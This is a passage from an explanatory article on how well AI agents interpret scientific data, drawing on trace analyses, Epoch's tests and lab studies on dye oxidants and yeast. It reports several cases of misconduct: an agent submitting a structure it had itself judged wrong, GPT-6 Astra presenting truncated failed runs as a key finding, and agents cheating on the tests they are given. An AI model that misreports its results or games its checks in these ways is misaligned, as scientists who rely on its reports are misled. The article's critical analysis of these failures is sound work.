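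Bayesian optimisation only takes the 5 per cent as a data point and updates its predictions. Language-model agents can read the raw signal, propose explanations and write a conclusion, so they could take over much more of the work.

### Eight kinds of problem

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on problems from eight scientific domains. In four of these, the agent mainly carries out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building a model of a catalyst's surface, training software to predict a material's properties, or operating an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine tip. In the fifth, it plans how to make a molecule from chemicals it can buy. In the other three, it must work out something hidden, such as the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the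 metal ions in a solution, or the layout of a network of resistors.

In the ion problem, the agent can add reagents, filter, measure acidity and hold a sample in a flame. Software calculates from thermodynamic data whether a solid forms and what colour it is. The easiest version has three to five possible ions with distinct chemistry. The hardest has at least 15, including some that react alike, such as silver and mercury. The sample is too small for the agent to try every test, so it has to choose ones that distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

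The microscope tasks gradually shift from following instructions to interpreting results. At the first level, the instructions specify every scan setting. At the last level, the agent gets only an objective and must choose where to scan and derive a mathematical relationship from the measurements. Indrajeet Mandal, who helped build these tasks on a real microscope, earlier led a study, published in Nature Communications in 2025, that evaluated agents running such an instrument.

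With detailed instructions, the best agents got near-perfect scores in molecular simulation and surface construction. On the hardest ion and spectroscopy problems, even the best scored below 60 per cent.

### How the agents reached their answers

A score doesn't show whether an agent tested its answer or guessed. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore examined 626 traces, which record everything an agent wrote and did during a run. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments to an answer. In a second pass, the model linked related steps, such as a test to the evidence it produced and that evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. Software then searched the linked steps for patterns such as ignored evidence, meaning evidence that led to no later judgement or hypothesis.

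In one trace, an agent was identifying a molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how many hydrogen atoms sit in each kind of position. It proposed a structure and simulated its spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogens where the real spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote that the structure was therefore wrong, but submitted it anyway, reasoning that simulations can contain errors. In another trace, a tool returned 20 candidate structures, including the correct one, but the agent guessed at other structures without going back to the list.

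The table shows the percentage of traces in which each pattern appeared at least once. The figures for individual models are averages across the domains, so they don't combine exactly into the overall figure.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence collected but not used | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| A hypothesis left untested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
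| No belief revised at any point | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| A belief revised after contrary evidence | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

The 68 per cent is the share of traces with at least one unused piece of evidence, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. If a trace contains 11 pieces and the agent has a 10 per cent chance of overlooking each, the chance of at least one oversight is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69 per cent. Longer investigations therefore look worse on this measure even if the agent is just as careful. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and made the most tool calls, also had the highest rate of unused evidence. The rate was also higher in the procedural domains (82 per cent) than in the three where agents had to find something hidden (60 per cent), and some of the unused evidence may have been routine output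 that the agents didn't need.

The 26 per cent figure has a similar problem, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Unresolved contradictions are better evidence of poor reasoning. They appeared in 23 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces and 24 per cent of GPT-4o's.

The labelling probably made the agents look somewhat worse than they were. The labelling model was instructed to leave out uncertain links, and a missing link can cause evidence that an agent used to be counted as ignored. Three experts reviewed 25 of the traces and agreed with the model on 95.7 per cent of items, but they were judging the labels and links it had produced, so the figure may not reflect links it had missed. The model also had access only to what the agents had written down, and an agent can use a result without mentioning it.

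All three models are now well behind the best. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b from 2025. Ríos-García and colleagues stress that the models' reasoning was similar in overall structure, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its beliefs after contrary evidence in about twice as many traces as GPT-4o. This is a reason to expect newer models to do better, though GPT-OSS-120b, also newer than GPT-4o, did worse. It produced malformed responses in 41 per cent of its traces, so formatting errors account for some of its failures.

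### Can better software around the model help?

A scaffold is the program around a language model that formats its instructions, passes its requests to tools and returns the output. Ríos-García and colleagues tested each language model with two scaffolds and found that the choice made little difference. To measure the scaffold's effect, they gave the models separate questions on knowledge and reasoning in each domain, then fitted a statistical model to predict success on the full problems. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variance that the statistical model explained, the domain and difficulty level for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent.

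But both scaffolds were simple, and they differed mainly in how the agent expressed its actions. Neither had a separate planner, a long-term memory or a second agent to criticise the first. The 1.5 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a scaffold that makes an agent list the evidence against its answer before submitting it. In Zhong and colleagues' study of scientific machine learning, a checklist and extra research instructions nearly doubled the agents' average improvements, although those tasks rewarded better scores rather than sounder conclusions.

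A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the problem lies in the model. Ríos-García and colleagues started agents partway through an earlier successful attempt. When the task was to train a prediction model, one or two good steps were enough to raise the success rate. In spectroscopy, ion identification and synthesis planning, a well-reasoned start didn't make the agents continue in the same way, and the success rate rose only when they received almost the whole solution.

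Performance was also unreliable across repeated attempts. In spectroscopy and ion identification, the chance of succeeding every time fell below 5 per cent within four to six attempts. Much of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities, since an agent that is right 60 per cent of the time has only an 8 per cent chance (0.6⁵) of being right five times in a row. For a chemist who wants one identification, the bigger problem is that four in ten of that agent's answers would be wrong and might look as convincing as the correct ones.

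### Newer models on research tasks

The research group Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own work, using the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected work of that quality from a person or sent it back for revision.

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted its results. It ran a pilot experiment on other language models but set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failed runs as a key finding about what the models could do. Rerunning a few of them with a higher limit would have revealed the problem in minutes.

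None of the six models tested in the next round, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any laboratory that plans to have an agent review its own conclusions.

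These tests used much better models than the ones Ríos-García and colleagues studied, yet at least some of the weaknesses remained. But Epoch's work is desk research about AI, with no samples or spectra. In the October round, models also did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones that require judgement, so a model that can't tell which result belongs at the top of a report may still be good at reading a chromatogram.

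### An agent that flags failed samples

The best evidence on whether AI agents can interpret results comes from the University of Toronto. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Opus 5 to an instrument that separates a mixture into its components and measures the mass of their molecules. They wanted to find the best oxidant for a reaction that joins two molecules of p-toluidine into a dye. People prepared 28 wells, 24 with six oxidants in four amounts each and four as controls. The agent chose the order in which to measure them and interpreted the results.

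The agent flagged two wells where the instrument might have failed to transfer a proper sample, and a third as a low-quality draw. The first two never gave usable data, and chemists agreed with the agent's assessment of the failures. A loop that recorded a failed transfer as a yield of zero would have treated it as evidence against the oxidant.

The agent also had to recognise the right product. Some oxidants used up nearly all the p-toluidine but turned little of it into dye, so ranking them by how much starting material disappeared would have been wrong. The agent identified the dye by its mass, the light it absorbed and the time it took to pass through the instrument, and by comparing the results with the controls.

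In the weakest wells, the agent noticed a problem with the signal. About 1.1 per cent of carbon atoms are a heavier isotope, so a molecule with 14 carbons, like this dye, should give a second peak roughly 15 per cent as high as the main one. The ratio in these wells was different because a carbon-rich impurity was leaving the instrument at the same time as the dye, so the agent reported the amounts of dye there as upper limits. This is good scientific practice, and more careful than GPT-6 Astra's report on its pilot experiment.

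The agent's ranking of the oxidants matched one from a separate analysis of the same data. Three chemists judged the agent's identification of the dye consistent with the evidence. The team also made a pure sample of the dye, which gave the same signals. The pure sample is the most convincing of these checks because only it added new evidence.

The ranking was fairly easy, though. The best well, with potassium permanganate, gave at least 12 times as much dye as any well with another oxidant. The next three oxidants were too close to rank reliably, given a measurement uncertainty of about 13 per cent, so agreement on their order means little. Liu and colleagues ran each reaction only once, on a single plate. Three flagged wells are also too few to estimate how often the agent would miss a bad sample or reject a good one.

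People set the limits of the campaign, and one person told the agent to measure every well. Within those limits, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. Liu and colleagues later replayed the recorded data with a cap on the number of measurements, so that the agent had to use each result to decide what to measure next. It typically reached the best well at about the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. When the cap was high enough to cover the whole plate, the agent measured the wells in sequence and reached the best one at the 21st measurement.

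### Nine hypotheses about yeast

People chose the one question that the dye campaign addressed. By contrast, Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has built a system that produces its own hypotheses about yeast and tests them on an updated version of the robot Eve. The university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), credits the system with generating hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting results.

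*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a more limited role for the language model. The researchers started with a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast. Logic software searched it for patterns, and a regression linked the patterns to amino acid levels in yeast strains that each lacked one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, one of which was that cells with less arginine are more resistant to caffeine. Agents based on GPT-4o then designed the experiments.

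The robots grew yeast with and without a stressor such as caffeine, and with different amounts of the amino acid. They also tested a second amino acid that should have had no effect, to check that any change was specific to the first. A mass spectrometer measured whether the cells had taken up the amino acid. A fixed statistical test that people had chosen then compared growth under both the stressor and the amino acid with the growth their separate effects would predict, so the language model didn't decide what the results meant.

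The group evaluated nine hypotheses, one of them using data it already had.

| Effect on resistance to the stressor | Hypotheses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the predicted direction | 3 | Arginine made caffeine more harmful |
| In the opposite direction | 3 | Lysine protected cells from a high concentration of sugar |
| No clear effect | 3 | Arginine didn't protect cells from lithium |

Three of the six clear effects went in the predicted direction, the number expected by chance. Six results are too few to show that the predictions are no better than chance, but they provide no evidence that the predictions are better. Brunnsåker and colleagues recorded the failures as well as the successes, and the unexpected effects may still be worth following up.

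Each hypothesis also predicted both that adding a nutrient would raise its level inside the cells and that the higher level would change their resistance. Only the arginine and caffeine experiment supported both predictions. Adding glutamate, for example, made cells more sensitive to the compound spermine, as predicted, but didn't clearly raise the glutamate level inside them. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that something the cells make from glutamate was responsible. That is plausible, but it is a new hypothesis that needs its own test.

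The system also completed one follow-up round. After an experiment with formic acid, a regression suggested that aminoadipate might help cells survive the acid. The robots tested it, and growth was about 7 per cent higher per millimole per litre than predicted from the separate effects. The paper describes this as a partial rescue that confirms the hypothesis.

The statistical test alone doesn't justify the word "rescue". Both compounds were highly toxic by themselves. Suppose formic acid cuts growth to 20 per cent of normal and aminoadipate cuts it to 50 per cent. The expected growth with both is 10 per cent. If the cells reach 15 per cent, the test result is a positive interaction, even though they are growing worse than with formic acid alone. Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that this kind of saturation may have affected the result. In their summary table, the level of aminoadipate inside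 the cells also moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. The data support an interaction between the two compounds, but more evidence is needed to claim that aminoadipate makes yeast resistant to formic acid.

People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates and files between machines, and checked each experiment for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond setting its scope and limitations. That may be true of running an experiment and calculating the statistics, but it leaves out explaining why glutamate had an effect without building up in the cells, or deciding whether 7 per cent amounts to a rescue. The language model suggested some biological mechanisms, but the group made little use of them. King says in the announcement that people remain essential for "interpreting broader scientific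 significance".

### Agents and scientists on the same data

Neither the dye study nor the yeast study had scientists interpret the same raw data without seeing the system's answer. The chemists in Toronto reviewed an identification that the agent had already proposed, and accepting a reasonable answer is easier than finding one. Epoch's criteria come from human work, but they measure whether a model's output is acceptable, not how often people make the same mistakes.

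Ríos-García and colleagues write that a human practitioner would adapt their reasoning to the problem. Their main analysis compares models only with one another, so it can't show how much models differ from people. Chemistry students also leave hypotheses untested and explain away awkward peaks. Experts do too, as when reviewers passed the A-Lab's misread diffraction data. Without records of how people reason through the same problems, nobody can tell whether 26 per cent is a low rate of belief revision.

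A fair comparison would give agents and scientists the same files, some with planted faults such as an empty vial, a swapped label or a hidden impurity. It would count the good results each rejected as well as the faults each missed, since an agent could catch every fault by rejecting every result. It would also record the time taken. An agent that misses slightly more faults than a specialist could still be useful if nobody would otherwise check the data until the campaign is over.

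### When a correct result is enough

Ríos-García and colleagues think that a correct answer counts as knowledge only if it is justified, and that an agent hasn't justified its conclusion if it ignores contrary evidence. One objection is that scientists rely on many things that don't reason. A chemist trusts a thermometer because it has given the right temperature in the past. An agent with a long record of correct answers on similar problems could earn the same kind of trust, even if its reasoning traces were muddled.

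Lotz and Wenzel (2026) take a similar, practical position in *Research with AI Agents*. They say that people can't judge a result's value from the use of AI alone, and that agents are most efficient where people can check the result against a criterion set in advance.

In repeated optimisation, a correct result is normally enough, even if the agent explains it wrongly. Suppose an agent believes that a catalyst works because it is acidic, when the real reason is the size of its pores. After 40 experiments the agent finds a version that yields 90 per cent. Five fresh repeats give between 88 and 91 per cent, so the yield is real even though the explanation is false. The false explanation probably wasted some experiments, but the laboratory can measure that waste by comparing the agent with another search method.

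This holds only if the score reflects what people want and the agent can't tamper with it, and agents sometimes cheat on the tests they are given. It also holds only under the conditions the laboratory tested. If a manufacturer moves the reaction to a larger reactor and has to change the catalyst's shape, the explanation matters as much as the yield, because engineers who follow the agent's theory will preserve the acidity and ignore the pores.

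Nobody knows at the time whether an agent's one-off claim is correct, so readers also need to know how often the agent's claims are right. Suppose two agents each examine 100 hypotheses, 30 of which are true, and both report all the true ones. The careful agent drops 90 per cent of the false ones when the evidence goes against them, so it makes 37 reports and 81 per cent of them are right. The careless agent drops only 20 per cent, so it makes 86 reports and 35 per cent are right. A single true report looks the same from either agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes the similar point that, for agents in general, one completed run can show that a task is feasible but is little evidence of how often the agent would succeed.

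To judge an agent's interpretation of a result, people need to know how the agent treated the evidence against it. Reading the agent's reasoning trace helps, but a model can write a sensible explanation that had little to do with how it reached its answer. A better test is to change the evidence, as Gupta and colleagues did when they shuffled agents' experimental results. For example, a laboratory could remove the decisive peak from a spectrum and ask the agent to identify the compound again. If the answer and the stated confidence stay the same, the agent wasn't relying on that peak.

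The other option is to confirm the claim independently of the agent. Once the chemists in Toronto had made and measured the dye, the quality of the agent's reasoning hardly mattered to whether the identification was right. But the new experiment has to come out differently if a rival explanation is true. Adam's growth tests on the gene YIL033C didn't meet this condition. To find out whether the gene encodes glutaminase, someone would have to purify the protein and test directly whether it acts as that enzyme.
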